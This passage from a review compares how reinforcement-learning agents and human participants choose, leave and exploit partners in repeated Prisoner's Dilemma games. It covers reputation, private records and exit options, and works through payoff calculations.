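Ueshima and colleagues then made one agent always cooperate. If it could never disconnect, its partner learned to exploit it. If it could disconnect in every round, cooperation fell after about 100,000 episodes but then recovered. By the end of training, the agent that always cooperated chose to connect 63.4% of the time after its partner cooperated and 39.9% of the time after its partner defected. When the agents could change their connection only every second round, the figures were 32.7% and 28.5%, and cooperation collapsed.

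These averages are lower than expected if refusal alone made the partner cooperate. A partner that always wants to connect would earn about 0.63 a round by cooperating and 0.80 by defecting. For cooperation to earn more, the other agent would have to connect less than half as often after a defection as after cooperation. The averages combine 15 runs, so refusals may have been much more selective in some runs than in others.

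Ueshima and colleagues use ostracism to mean connecting with cooperators and disconnecting from defectors. In another condition, they made one agent follow this rule from the start but let it learn whether to cooperate. Cooperation did not emerge because both agents soon defected, which left the partner almost no chance to discover that cooperating would bring more connections. Being able to disconnect was not enough either. When the researchers stopped agents from learning when to connect, the agents connected at random and almost never both cooperated.

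When one agent played Tit-for-Tat, most runs ended in mutual cooperation with or without an option to disconnect. The Tit-for-Tat agent rarely learned to ostracize, because it could already protect itself by defecting. The option to disconnect made the largest difference to an agent that could not retaliate in the game.

This experiment had only two agents, so neither could leave for another partner and sorting could not occur. Its result therefore does not contradict the cooperation that Leung and Turrini's agents learned from scratch. In a larger population, a few cooperators may find each other by chance, and Russell and colleagues showed that sorting rewards cooperation only if agents differ in how often they cooperate. With two agents, an exploiter that leaves also has no new victim, so the experiment cannot test whether hit-and-run lasts.

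### When the reward includes a comparison with others

*Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) simulates 900 agents on a grid, where each learns both how to play and which of its four neighbors to play with. Two neighbors play only if both agree, and an agent makes the same move against all its partners in a round. Each agent receives a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation, *b* (greater than 1) for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 otherwise.

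The population began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Cooperation fell at first. If *b*, the reward for exploitation, was low enough, cooperation then recovered as cooperators formed clusters. When *b* was 1.20, nearly 99% of agents cooperated by the end, and agents were willing to play with about 90% of cooperating neighbors and 55% of defecting ones. When *b* was 1.26, only 29% cooperated, and agents were barely selective, willing to play with 85% of cooperating neighbors and 80% of defecting ones.

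The payoffs alone do not explain why agents avoided defectors, because a cooperator gets zero from a defector whether or not they play. Ren and Zeng added a comparison meant to represent social learning, so the agents did not learn only from their own payoffs and are poor evidence about selfish agents.

The reward multiplies an agent's recent average payoff by one plus the number of neighbors who made the same move. It then subtracts the population's average payoff for the opposite move, multiplied by the number of neighbors who made that move, and divides the result by five.

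Suppose an agent has three cooperating neighbors and one that defects, all willing to play, and *b* is 1.20. In Ren and Zeng's results for that value, cooperators earned 3.52 on average and defectors 1.41. If the agent steadily cooperates, it earns 3 points and receives a reward of

(4 × 3 − 1 × 1.41) / 5 = 2.1.

If it steadily defects, it earns 3.6 points but receives a reward of

(2 × 3.6 − 3 × 3.52) / 5 = −0.7.

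The formula therefore penalizes an exploiter among cooperators even though the exploiter gets a higher payoff. If three of the four neighbors defected, the formula would favor defection. Rewarding agents for resembling their neighbors encourages clusters of similar agents, whichever partners they choose.

Partner choice still made a difference. Ren and Zeng also trained agents with the same reward but no choice of neighbors. When *b* was 1.1, 99% of these agents cooperated, about the same as with choice. When *b* was 1.2, only 18% did, compared with 98% of those that could choose. Memory also mattered near this point. When *b* was 1.22, agents that considered only the latest round ended with about 19% cooperation, while those that considered the last four continued to cooperate.

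### What a selfish reward shows about an agent

Anastassacos and colleagues, Leung and Turrini, and Ueshima and colleagues rewarded agents only for their own game payoffs. Where these agents cooperated, concern for a partner cannot be the reason, because nothing in training rewarded it. This is good evidence that designers do not always have to build in fairness or generosity, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would treat a partner if the incentives changed.

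In the study by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents learned to choose cooperators while most agents were still exploiting the partners they chose. They kept choosing cooperators later, when most agents cooperated in return. A record of partner choices alone would show the same preference for cooperators in both periods, but would not reveal whether it led to exploitation or to a stable partnership.

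The most direct evidence comes from the always-cooperating agent of Ueshima and colleagues. The learner paired with this agent came to exploit its partner when the partner could not disconnect, and to cooperate more when the partner could disconnect in every round, even though the learner's algorithm and payoffs were the same in every version. This shows that a selfish learner may treat the same generous partner well or badly depending on whether that partner can disconnect. It does not test an agent with more freedom than its partner, because neither agent could disconnect in the version without exits.

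Apparent loyalty can also be a response to payoffs. In the network model, agents learned to drop defectors when they lost a point by being exploited, and many learned to keep them when being exploited earned as much as mutual cooperation. In both games, agents learned from the payoff that followed each decision about a tie.

Limited information may also have made agents cooperate more than their rewards required. Leung and Turrini's agents saw a partner's last move but not the round number. A selfish agent that knew it was in the twentieth and last round could have gained 2 points by defecting against a cooperator, and defection could then have spread backward to earlier rounds.

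A trained agent may behave better than its incentives would predict, at least for a while. A Tit-for-Tat agent that sees only its partner's last move cannot tell whether that partner is free to leave. If it met a cooperator who could not leave, it would probably cooperate at first, because it had learned to cooperate with cooperators. If it kept learning, it would occasionally try defecting and discover that this partner could not leave, and its behavior could change.

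## How much depends on knowing a stranger's record

In the experiments where exploitation faded, a new partner could see a defector's last move, so the defector could not escape its record by changing partners. Two studies published in 2026 removed this information and got different results. In one, agents that chose their partners mostly ended up exploiting or being exploited. In the other, agents that met as complete strangers learned to cooperate.

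### Agents that know only their own dealings

*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules used by Anastassacos and colleagues, in which each agent picks a partner that cannot refuse and the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, but limits what agents can see. Each of the 30 agents remembers only the last move that each other agent made against it, so it knows nothing about how a partner has treated anyone else. It uses this memory both to pick a partner and to decide whether to cooperate.

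Exploitation became the most common outcome after about 5,000 episodes. Some mutual cooperation survived, whereas random matching leads almost entirely to mutual defection. Leung and colleagues think that some agents had learned to cooperate, but that the lack of information kept this group from growing.

At one point, each agent that always cooperated attracted an average of 18 different partners per episode. That number later settled at about nine, in a population where most agents always defected. Cooperating still attracted partners, but most of them were probably exploiters.

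Private records help a defector. Suppose it plays once with each of 29 Tit-for-Tat agents, all of which last saw it cooperate. If records are private, it can exploit every one of them and earn 116 points, while a cooperator would earn 87. If records are public, the other agents see its first defection and defect against it, so it earns only 32. Even with private records, its advantage over a cooperator is temporary when every partner plays Tit-for-Tat. Once it has exploited everyone, it earns 1 point a game while a cooperator earns 3, so the cooperator overtakes it after about 15 more games. But a defector that finds an agent that always cooperates can exploit it indefinitely.

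A defector can lose out even if its partners recognize it only some of the time. If a Tit-for-Tat partner knows about its last defection with probability *p*, the defector expects

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

This is less than the 3 points it could get by cooperating if *p* is above one third.

Leung and colleagues tested partial information by letting agents use everyone's actual last move with a set probability, and only their own memories otherwise. When the probability was 0.3, mutual cooperation reached about 85%. Higher probabilities mainly helped agents reach that level sooner, and at 0.8 the results matched those from full information. The calculation is too simple to predict the exact threshold, partly because agents also meet the same partners again. But it suggests that the threshold depends on the payoffs, and would rise from one third to one half if the payoff for exploitation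 were 5 instead of 4. Leung and colleagues did not vary the payoffs.

They also changed who learns from a meeting. In the original design, only the agent that picks the partner updates its estimate of how good that choice was. If A picks B and exploits it, B may defect against A next time but learns nothing about whether to pick A as a partner. When both agents learned from each meeting, mutual cooperation rose from below 20% to above 40%, even though agents still relied only on their own memories.

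### One witness per game

The observer model adds a single witness to each game. In every round, each agent takes a turn at starting a game, which proceeds as follows:

1. The agent checks the last move it has on record for every other agent and picks a partner.
2. The program picks a third agent at random to watch.
3. The two players look up each other's last recorded move, then cooperate or defect.
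4. Both players learn from the result how to play and whom to choose.
5. Each player records the other's move, and the observer records both.

The observer doesn't pass on what it saw, so only one outsider learns about each game. Even so, mutual cooperation rose above 90%, averaged over 20 simulations. The model also lets both players learn whom to choose, and agents reached 40% with that change alone, so 40% is the best baseline for judging the observer's effect.

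Between episodes 1,000 and 12,500, exploitation and mutual cooperation were about equally common, and the number of agents that always cooperated fell slightly. Tit-for-Tat then spread, and mutual cooperation rose sharply, passing 90% after about 17,000 episodes.

In the example of the defector and the 29 Tit-for-Tat agents, one witness per game is just enough to remove the defector's advantage. On average, about 11 of the 29 would have seen it defect against someone else before they played it, so it would earn about 84 points, slightly less than the cooperator's 87.

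Observation also encouraged agents to try more partners, an average of 4.26 per episode compared with 1.5 when they had only their own memories. Leung and colleagues explain that agents with little information tended to go back to partners they already knew, which worked badly when those partners changed their behavior. With observers, other agents chose Tit-for-Tat agents much more often. This helped Tit-for-Tat survive, and its retaliation made defection less profitable.

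Cooperation declined in larger populations, to about 85% with 50 agents, but adding a second observer to each game brought it back above 90%. A likely reason for the decline is that records become outdated. An agent plays about two games per round, one that it starts and, on average, one that another agent starts. With 30 agents, any particular outsider would watch it play about once every 14 rounds. With 50 agents, the gap would grow to about 24 rounds, but a second observer would reduce it to 12.

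The results also depended on how often agents tried actions at random. When Leung and colleagues lowered this rate from 1% to 0.5%, cooperation began to rise at about episode 25,000 instead of 12,500. When they raised it to 5%, agents learned faster, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. More agents learned to cooperate unconditionally, which made the population easier to exploit.

Agents can also learn about each other secondhand. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) found that cooperation depended on how far agents' opinions of each other spread, but the agents did not choose their partners, and their reputations directly affected their rewards.

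### Knowing who a partner is

An agent's record shows what it did, while its identity lets others recognize it when they meet again. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) tested the two separately. Its 32 agents chose partners using a record of each agent's most recent move, or of its last five or ten. In half of the versions, agents could also see a number identifying each partner.

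Adding an identity number reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% when only one past move was visible. With five or ten moves visible, mutual cooperation was above 50% and not clearly different from the versions without the number.

Son and colleagues explain that defectors used other agents' identities to find those that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. Recognizing individuals removes some of the risk of retaliation that defectors faced in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues.

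This may help explain why exploitation was so common when agents had only their own memories. Each memory was about a particular agent, so a defector could learn which agents were safe to exploit and keep returning to them. The comparison is imperfect, because in that experiment identity could affect only the choice of partner. Once two agents were playing, each decided whether to cooperate using only the other's last recorded move.

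### Learning to defect at the first meeting

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell and colleagues gave agents even less information. Twenty agents played the opting-out game for 20 rounds per episode, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent knew nothing about a new partner, even if the two had played before. But it could learn one rule for playing at a first meeting and another for later rounds with the same partner, when it could respond to the partner's last move. It could also learn separate rules for leaving after a first meeting and leaving later.

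| Episodes | First meeting | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | Agents learn to defect, then either stay with everyone or leave only cooperators | Some agents shift toward defection, and most change partners |
| 100 to 10,000 | Little change | Defection spreads, and some agents learn Out-for-Tat |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Little change | Out-for-Tat becomes the most common rule for leaving |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Little change | Unconditional cooperation and Tit-for-Tat replace constant defection |
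| 1 million onward | Most agents defect and then stay | Most agents cooperate, and many leave defectors |

Mutual cooperation reached about 75% by episode 5 million and then leveled off. Agents that could not choose whether to stay with a partner quickly learned to defect. Sorting can therefore work without a record of strangers, because an agent can judge a partner after meeting it and stay if it cooperates.

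The closest comparison is Leung and Turrini's earlier experiment, which used the same payoffs and number of agents but let agents see a new partner's last move. About 85% of those agents eventually cooperated, which puts about 70% to 85% of all agents in pairs where both cooperated. The 75% mutual cooperation here may therefore not be any worse. But learning took much longer without the information. Mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection within 20,000 episodes in the earlier experiment, while here constant defection remained common in later rounds until after episode 100,000.

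The agents had learned a version of what Berker and Conitzer call hazing, in which new partners begin with low payoffs. In theory, a single opening round of defection is not quite enough to deter exploitation with these payoffs, because an agent that defects twice and then leaves can average as much as a steady cooperator.

The learned population still contained some defectors, and this made cheating less attractive. Let *q* be the chance that a new partner cooperates in the second round. An agent that defects twice and then leaves averages

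(1 + 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*)) / 2 = 1 + 2*q* per round.

This is below 3 unless every new partner cooperates in the second round. In the run that Russell and colleagues examined closely, all the cooperators eventually had cooperating partners, and the defectors could exploit only each other.

More flexible strategies led to less cooperation. When agents could learn separate rules for the first round, the second round and all later rounds, mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. Most agents defected in the first two rounds with a partner and cooperated more from the third round on.

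The longer opening explains only part of the decline. If no pair ever separated, a second round of defection would lower the maximum possible mutual cooperation from 95% to 90%. Agents that changed partners would also have to repeat both rounds each time. Russell and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of strategies and frequent changes of partner made it harder for agents to learn which behavior would be rewarded in the long run.

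### Why agents first left cooperators and then stopped

Early in training, many agents learned Reverse Out-for-Tat for first meetings, so they left partners who had cooperated and stayed with those who had defected. This makes sense for an agent that has just defected. If its partner cooperated, the agent has earned 5 points and may face retaliation if it stays. A new partner would not know about the defection and might also cooperate, so the agent could defect and leave again.

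If the partner also defected, the agent has less to gain by leaving, since a new partner will probably defect too. If it stays, its present partner may be willing to cooperate in the next round. Russell and colleagues add that because agents leave cooperators after exploiting them, lasting partnerships begin on equal terms, with both partners having defected.

Hit-and-run became less profitable as agents learned to defect against strangers. In later rounds, an agent that left a cooperating partner would usually get 1 point in the next round instead of 3. By episode 100,000 of the run that Russell and colleagues examined closely, no agent used Reverse Out-for-Tat in later rounds.

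Reverse Out-for-Tat remained common after first meetings, probably because it no longer made much difference. Almost every new partner defected, and both Reverse Out-for-Tat and Always Stay keep a partner who defects. The two rules differ only after a new partner cooperates, which had become rare, so agents had few chances to learn which was better. An agent with Reverse Out-for-Tat may therefore hardly ever leave a cooperator.

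When agents expect strangers to defect, they have less to gain by leaving a partner. An agent with a steadily cooperating partner and *k* rounds left will earn 3*k* points by staying. If it switches to someone who defects once and then cooperates, it will earn 1 + 3(*k* − 1), which is 2 points less.

An agent that leaves a bad partner loses the same amount. If it always cooperates and its partner defects in a fraction *f* of the *k* rounds left, it earns 3(1 − *f*)*k* by staying and 3*k* − 2 by leaving, so it should leave when *f* is greater than 2/(3*k*). With ten rounds left, it should tolerate a partner who defects up to one time in 15, and with two rounds left, up to one time in three. Leaving loses it more if some strangers never cooperate, because it may have to try several before finding a good partner. Hostile strangers discourage hit-and-run, but they also make a victim more dependent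 on the partner who exploits it.

Evolutionary simulations by Graser and colleagues suggest that cooperation can survive without information about strangers. Across a wide range of payoffs and partnership lengths, average cooperation was 42% higher when individuals could leave a partner than when they couldn't. The figure depends on the range they chose, but cooperation was never lower with the option to leave.

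Graser and colleagues also found that leaving a defector can be worse for others than staying to punish it. They compared two strategies that defect once with a new partner and then cooperate. If the partner defects later, one strategy defects for as long as the pair lasts, and the other leaves. Staying to punish hurts defectors more when they are rare, because leaving frees them to exploit someone else, but leaving can hurt them more when they are common, because they then mostly meet other defectors. For the individual, leaving was better unless defectors were so common that they were already taking over.

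### Why the two studies had different results

The agents that knew only their own dealings had more information than those in *Defection at First Sight*, because they could remember every past partner, not just the current one. But they cooperated much less, so the amount of information alone cannot explain the difference.

| | Agents that remember their own dealings | Agents that meet as strangers |
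|---|---|---|
| How agents get partners | Each agent picks one | The program pairs them at random |
| Escape from a bad partner | None if the partner keeps picking the agent | Either agent can leave after any round |
| What an agent remembers | Every other agent's last move against it | The current partner's last move |
| Separate rule for new partners | No | Yes |
| Payoff for exploitation | 4 | 5 |
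| Mutual cooperation | Below 20%, or above 40% if both agents learn whom to choose | About 75% |

The most likely explanation is that victims in the first study could not refuse a partner, so a defector that found an unconditional cooperator could pick it in every round. In the second study, a defector had to take whichever partner it got, and a victim could leave after one round. The agents of Anastassacos and colleagues eventually cooperated under the same rules as the first study, so active choice does not always lead to lasting exploitation. But those agents could see everyone's last move, so a defector that exploited one agent also risked retaliation from others. Public records therefore seem to matter most when agents can pursue partners that cannot refuse them.

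Older simulations by Ashlock and colleagues suggest that the right to refuse can partly make up for missing information. Their 30 players also chose partners using only their own past dealings, but they could turn down an offer. Most populations evolved to nearly full cooperation, and nearly all the others settled into defecting once against each new partner and then cooperating. This happened even though, with the standard settings, a defector could exploit a new partner twice before being refused. A player expected 3 points from a stranger and refused anyone from whom it expected less than 1.6. Being exploited once lowered the estimate to 2.1, and a second time to 1.47. The simulations are not a direct test of learned cooperation, because the strategies evolved and the rule for choosing partners was fixed.

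The ability to treat strangers differently may also matter. When agents had only their own memories, they based each move on whether their partner's last recorded move was cooperation or defection. They had no separate rule for a partner they had never met, so they could not learn to defect once and then cooperate. The higher payoff for exploitation in the second study should have made cooperation harder, so it cannot explain why agents in that study cooperated more.

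Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the agents in the first study a right to refuse, then a separate rule for first meetings, and then both. The agents would also need enough training. Leung and colleagues describe changes over tens of thousands of episodes, while the agents in *Defection at First Sight* took hundreds of thousands to stop defecting constantly. The two studies used different learning methods, so their episode counts are not directly comparable, but much longer training might still have reduced exploitation among agents with private memories.

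## How people change partners in repeated laboratory games

People in the one-shot experiments on exit had a single chance to leave. In repeated games, people can also look for a better partner, learn from being left, or exploit one partner after another. Researchers have observed this behavior over dozens of rounds, in one case using almost the same game that they gave to learning agents.

### Pairs that either person can end

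Zhang and colleagues recruited 264 students at Beijing Normal University, none with a background in game theory or economics. Students earned 4 points for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a partner and 1 for being exploited. They played 65 to 80 rounds, and the researchers analyzed the first 60.

In the first version, only the computer could end a partnership, which it did with a probability of one in six after each round. In the second, either partner could also end the partnership. In the third, everyone got a new partner every round.

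| Share of choices that were cooperative | Only the computer splits pairs | Either partner can also leave | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 10 | 64% | 56% | 39% |
| Rounds 51 to 60 | 80% | 58% | 28% |
| All 60 rounds | 72% | 56% | 32% |

The option to leave seems to increase cooperation compared with constant reshuffling but reduce it compared with lasting pairs, much as Boone and Macy's two experiments would suggest. In the simulations of Graser and colleagues, however, individuals cooperated more when they could leave than when they had to stay. This was partly because the simulated populations regularly collapsed into universal defection and recovered sooner when individuals could leave. The students in lasting pairs cooperated in 64% of their early choices, so they had no such collapse to recover from, which may be why they cooperated more without the option.

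The students' decisions to leave depended on their own last move as well as their partner's.

| Player's last move | Partner's last move | Chance that the player chose to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | 6% |
| Cooperated | Defected | 33% |
| Defected | Cooperated | 35% |
| Defected | Defected | 43% |

Zhang and colleagues also report overall leaving rates of 8% after a partner cooperated and 47% after a partner defected. The 47% figure should be an average of two separate rates but is higher than both, so the rates after defection are only approximate. Even so, people left much more often after defection than after cooperation.

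Cooperators rarely left other cooperators, but either player could end the pair, and players chose to end about 10% of cooperating pairs after each round. Together with the computer's random splits, this would reduce the average life of a steadily cooperating pair from six rounds to about four. That is probably one reason why cooperation was lower than in pairs that only the computer could split.

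There was some sign of hit-and-run. Players who had just exploited a cooperator were about six times as likely to leave as those who had cooperated with one. Some may have been looking for a new victim, and others may have wanted to avoid retaliation. Still, about two thirds of exploiters stayed. With these payoffs, hit-and-run would have earned more than staying in a cooperating pair only if more than two thirds of strangers cooperated. In the version with the option to leave, only 56% of all choices were cooperative, and the rate among strangers was probably lower.

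About two thirds of cooperators whose partner defected stayed with that partner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some wanted to punish the partner by defecting in return, while others kept cooperating, hoping the partner would change.

This patience may have lowered cooperation overall. In the researchers' evolutionary model, everyone follows Out-for-Tat, but some individuals always cooperate and others always defect. With the experiment's payoffs and its one-in-six chance of a random split, the two types earn the same when 82% of the population cooperates. This mixture is stable because defectors earn more when the share of cooperators is higher, and cooperators earn more when it is somewhat lower. In the stable mixture, only about 54% of the strangers looking for a partner are cooperators, because most cooperators already have one. If the share of cooperators starts below about 18%, they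 meet each other too rarely and die out.

The students cooperated much less than 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to students staying with defectors, which gave defectors more rounds with the same partner than the model allows.

### Networks in which people choose their ties

In a network, a person can drop one partner and keep the rest. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) compared fixed networks, networks that the computer reshuffled every round, and networks that players could change slowly or quickly, in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) describe the design in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. Online participants played in groups of about 20, with a fifth of all possible ties in place at the start. A cooperator gave up 50 points for each neighbor, and each neighbor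 received 100, while a defector gave up no points and gave none to neighbors. Players had to make the same move toward all their neighbors, and after each round there was an 80% chance of another.

After each round, the computer picked 10% of all pairs in the slow version and 30% in the fast one. It showed one member of each chosen pair how the other had just behaved and let that person make or break the tie. In a group of 20, each person made about one such decision per round in the slow version and nearly three in the fast one.

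Cooperation declined in the fixed, reshuffled and slow networks, but stayed high in the fast ones. Players were more likely to break ties with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, also found more cooperation when people could break ties, which they did mostly with defectors. Their participants played a separate game with each partner, so changing ties helps cooperation even when players can treat each partner differently.

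Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave players more control. Each game had 24 players and 12 rounds. With each partner, a player earned 4 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 7 for exploiting the partner, and lost 1 for being exploited. Everyone started with five partners and could see every other player's moves in the last five rounds. Players chose whom to approach or drop. A new tie needed both players' consent, but either could end an existing one.

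When players could change ties after every round or every third round, cooperation mostly stayed between 80% and 100% until near the end of the game, when it dropped to the level of the fixed networks, where it had fallen steadily. Even three changes per person over the whole game clearly increased cooperation. In the slow networks of Rand and colleagues, players had about one decision about a tie every round, yet cooperated no more than those in fixed networks. Wang and colleagues think the results differed because their own players could choose particular partners and refuse others, while players in the earlier experiment could act only on pairs the computer picked and could not refuse a new tie.

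In Wang and colleagues' experiment, more frequent changes of partner brought smaller and smaller gains in cooperation. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, a study of 1,529 people in 90 networks, found the most cooperation at intermediate rates of change. In both studies, a little freedom to change ties produced much of the gain in cooperation, but it remains unclear whether a great deal of freedom is harmful.

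### Why players seldom cut ties with defectors

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, cooperators ended up with more cooperating partners than expected by chance, mostly because people refused some proposed ties and never proposed others. Defectors were more than twice as likely to propose a tie to another defector as to a cooperator. Dropping defectors contributed less, since only 10% of all changes were cuts, including cuts of ties with cooperators. Cooperators accepted about 40% of the new ties that defectors proposed and rarely cut those ties afterward.

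The payoffs explain this tolerance. A cooperator could use a change to drop a defector and save 1 point a round, or to add a cooperator and gain 4. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, a cooperator lost 50 points to each defecting neighbor and gained 50 from each cooperating one. Players there could also break a tie without using up a chance to make another, so they had more reason to break ties.

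As people kept adding ties, defecting became more tempting. A player who switched to defection gained 3 extra points from every cooperating partner, or 15 points with five partners and 69 with all 23. In some versions, nearly everyone had a tie with everyone else by the fourth round. With hardly any ties left to add, players no longer had a better use for a change than cutting a tie with a defector. But when a few defectors appeared in later rounds, cooperators started defecting instead of cutting them off, and defection spread.

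To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues raised the loss from being exploited to 5 points and made two defectors who played each other lose 1 point each. Dropping a defector was now worth more than adding a cooperator. Cuts rose to 22% of changes to ties, and cooperation lasted until close to the end of the game, even though the new payoffs also made cooperating riskier. In seven of the nine games in which players could change ties, more than 90% of players cooperated in at least nine of the 12 rounds.

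As with the network agents of Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, staying with a defector is therefore weak evidence of loyalty.

### Moving away without knowing who is who

Efferson, Roca and colleagues (2016), in *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, removed nearly all the information that helps people choose partners. Groups of 31 or 35 people played for 100 rounds on a grid of 144 cells. Before each round, a person could ask to move to an empty cell nearby. Everyone then played with the people in the eight surrounding cells. Players knew how many neighbors they had in the last round and how much they had earned, but could not identify anyone or look up past behavior. Moving therefore let people escape bad neighbors without letting them choose good ones.

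Each player could keep 20 points or contribute them. The program doubled each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and the contributor's neighbors, and these shares did not shrink when neighborhoods overlapped. A player with one neighbor therefore lost nothing by contributing, while a player with two lost a third of the 20 points and a player with eight lost seven ninths.

In a control version, the researchers reused the pattern of occupied cells from the first version but assigned new participants to those cells at random every round. This kept neighborhood sizes the same, so cooperators could not do better in the first version than in the control just because people had spread out.

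When people could choose where to go, cooperation held at about 40% for most of the game. In the control, the rate was a little over 20%, judging by the reported difference between the versions. Over the last 50 rounds of the control, defectors out-earned cooperators by more than a quarter of the initial 20 points. When people could choose where to go, cooperators and defectors earned the same on average.

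Cooperators moved about as often as defectors (32% of the time versus 30%). But cooperators tended to leave neighborhoods where few others cooperated, while defectors' moves had no clear relation to how much their neighbors cooperated.

People who asked to move had to say what they would do if the request succeeded and if it failed, and the program carried out whichever choice applied. Among those who had just cooperated, 78% chose to cooperate if they moved and 48% if they had to stay. Among those who had just defected, the figures were 15% and 11%. Many people who want to leave are therefore willing to cooperate but have uncooperative partners. In Hauk and Nagel's experiment, people who had to play after choosing exit cooperated only 19% of the time, but that figure combined people with very different histories.

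Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also let people move around a partly empty grid but found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Groups of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the edges stopped tolerating defectors next to them. Efferson and colleagues may have found a different result because their participants could move up to four cells in any direction, far enough to leave all their neighbors behind.

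### Leaving, punishing and threatening to leave

*Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2016) predicts that people punish more when they cannot escape a bad partner, and leave when they can find a better one. The games above only partly support this. Exploited students in Beijing stayed about two thirds of the time, and some retaliated. In the networks of Wang and colleagues, cooperators often responded to defectors by defecting, which also hurt their cooperating partners, even though they could have cut ties with only the defectors.

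People's experience outside the laboratory may matter more than the rules of the game. Arai (2022) studied 519 people in the United States, where people have many opportunities to form new relationships, and 520 in Japan, where they have fewer. Some participants saw a cue that they could switch partners. They noticed it, but their willingness to reciprocate and punish followed their view of the society around them instead. In both countries, those who thought other people could easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. This fits the prediction, although people who hold this view may also differ in other ways.

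People can punish a partner by leaving. In Nosenzo and Tufano's one-shot experiment, the option to cancel a game after seeing the partner's contribution more than doubled average contributions, while the option to decline in advance had no effect. People who had contributed more than their partner canceled 80% of the time, compared with 10% for those who had contributed the same or less.

Some players may have lost points by canceling. Suppose one player contributes 12 of 20 tokens and the other contributes 8. The first would earn 64 points and the second 76. If the first player cancels, both get 61, so the first gives up 3 points to take 15 from the other. The gap in contributions strongly predicted cancellation, and each extra token of difference raised the chance by about seven percentage points.

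The threat of cancellation made people contribute more, but actual cancellations offset almost all of the gain in earnings. If every game had gone ahead, the average contribution in the version with exit would have given each player about 69 points. But at least one player canceled in 76% of pairs, and average earnings were 64.6 points, almost the same as the 64.5 points people earned when they had to play. Players in pairs that went ahead earned an average of 76.4 points each.

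People's willingness to take risks clearly affected whether they entered a game in advance. Their optimism about other people had no clear effect, even though cooperators expected 48% of others to cooperate and free-riders expected only 31%.

This evidence favors the threat of leaving over self-selection at entry, at least among strangers who play once. The two are harder to separate over many rounds, because a person who leaves one partner also chooses whether to play with the next. In the networks Wang and colleagues studied, people cooperated more from the first round if they could later change partners. Nobody had yet left or sorted themselves, so the increase must have come from their expectations. They may have wanted to avoid being dropped or to attract new partners.

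Jordan and colleagues propose the second reason for the fast-changing networks in their data, where they suggest a defector surrounded by defectors might switch to cooperation to attract better neighbors. Switching for that reason would make little sense in a fixed network. Their evidence is mixed. Averaged over all rounds, people in the fast networks were still more likely to switch to cooperation when more of their neighbors had cooperated.

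### When partner choice weakens reputation

Partner choice could weaken reputation as a support for cooperation. In a fixed network, a person who cheats one neighbor may face retaliation from others who hear about it. If the cheater can drop those neighbors and find partners who have not heard, a bad reputation does less damage. But partner choice can also make reputation matter more, since people can use reputations to decide whom to approach.

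The first of these effects matters only if reputation supports cooperation in fixed networks. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*. They had 156 people play repeated two-person games in groups of six. Some learned only the results of their own games, while others learned the results of every game in their group. The extra information did not increase cooperation, so there was no reputation effect for partner choice to weaken.

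In many experiments on changing networks, players can both change partners and see how possible partners have behaved. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* aimed to separate the effects of these two advantages with 2,675 participants. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of such research, reports that information about reputation is important when people choose partners but might not be necessary. The experiments in Beijing and Zurich also suggest that it might not be necessary, since people there maintained some cooperation although they knew nothing about the strangers they would meet.

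This evidence suggests that people depend less on public records than the agents did. Most of the agents that had to choose partners from their own memories ended up defecting. Unlike the people in these experiments, though, those agents could not refuse or leave a partner who kept choosing them. The evidence also does not show that partner choice usually weakens reputation.

### How people compare with trained agents

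The table sets the students of Zhang and colleagues beside the two groups of agents that played the opting-out game.

| | Students | Agents that saw a stranger's last move | Agents that met as strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Zhang and colleagues | Leung and Turrini | Russell and colleagues |
| Payoffs | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Leaving | 85% left defectors significantly more often than cooperators | Out-for-Tat most common, then Always Stay | Out-for-Tat common after the first round together |
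| First move with a new partner | Often cooperative early in the game | Could depend on the partner's last move | Mostly defection |
| Cooperation at the end | 58% of choices | About 85% of agents | About 75% mutual cooperation |

Both people and agents tended to leave defectors more often than cooperators. Only about 3% of the students left cooperators significantly more often than defectors, and the corresponding strategy, Reverse Out-for-Tat, also disappeared from the later rounds of partnerships among trained agents. But the two groups were less similar than their shared labels suggest, because the studies assigned the labels differently. Zhang and colleagues counted students as following Out-for-Tat if they left defectors significantly more often than cooperators, even if they usually stayed with both. The studies of agents labeled each agent by the action it valued more. By that standard,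 many students would probably count as Always Stay, since on average the students stayed with a defector about half the time.

The agents eventually cooperated more than the students, but they needed far more practice. A student played at most 80 rounds, while an agent in Leung and Turrini's longest runs played 4 million. The students cooperated 56% of the time in the first ten rounds. The agents first learned to defect, and mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection only after thousands of episodes. The students' cooperation hardly changed over 60 rounds, so there is little reason to think they were at an early stage of the same learning process.

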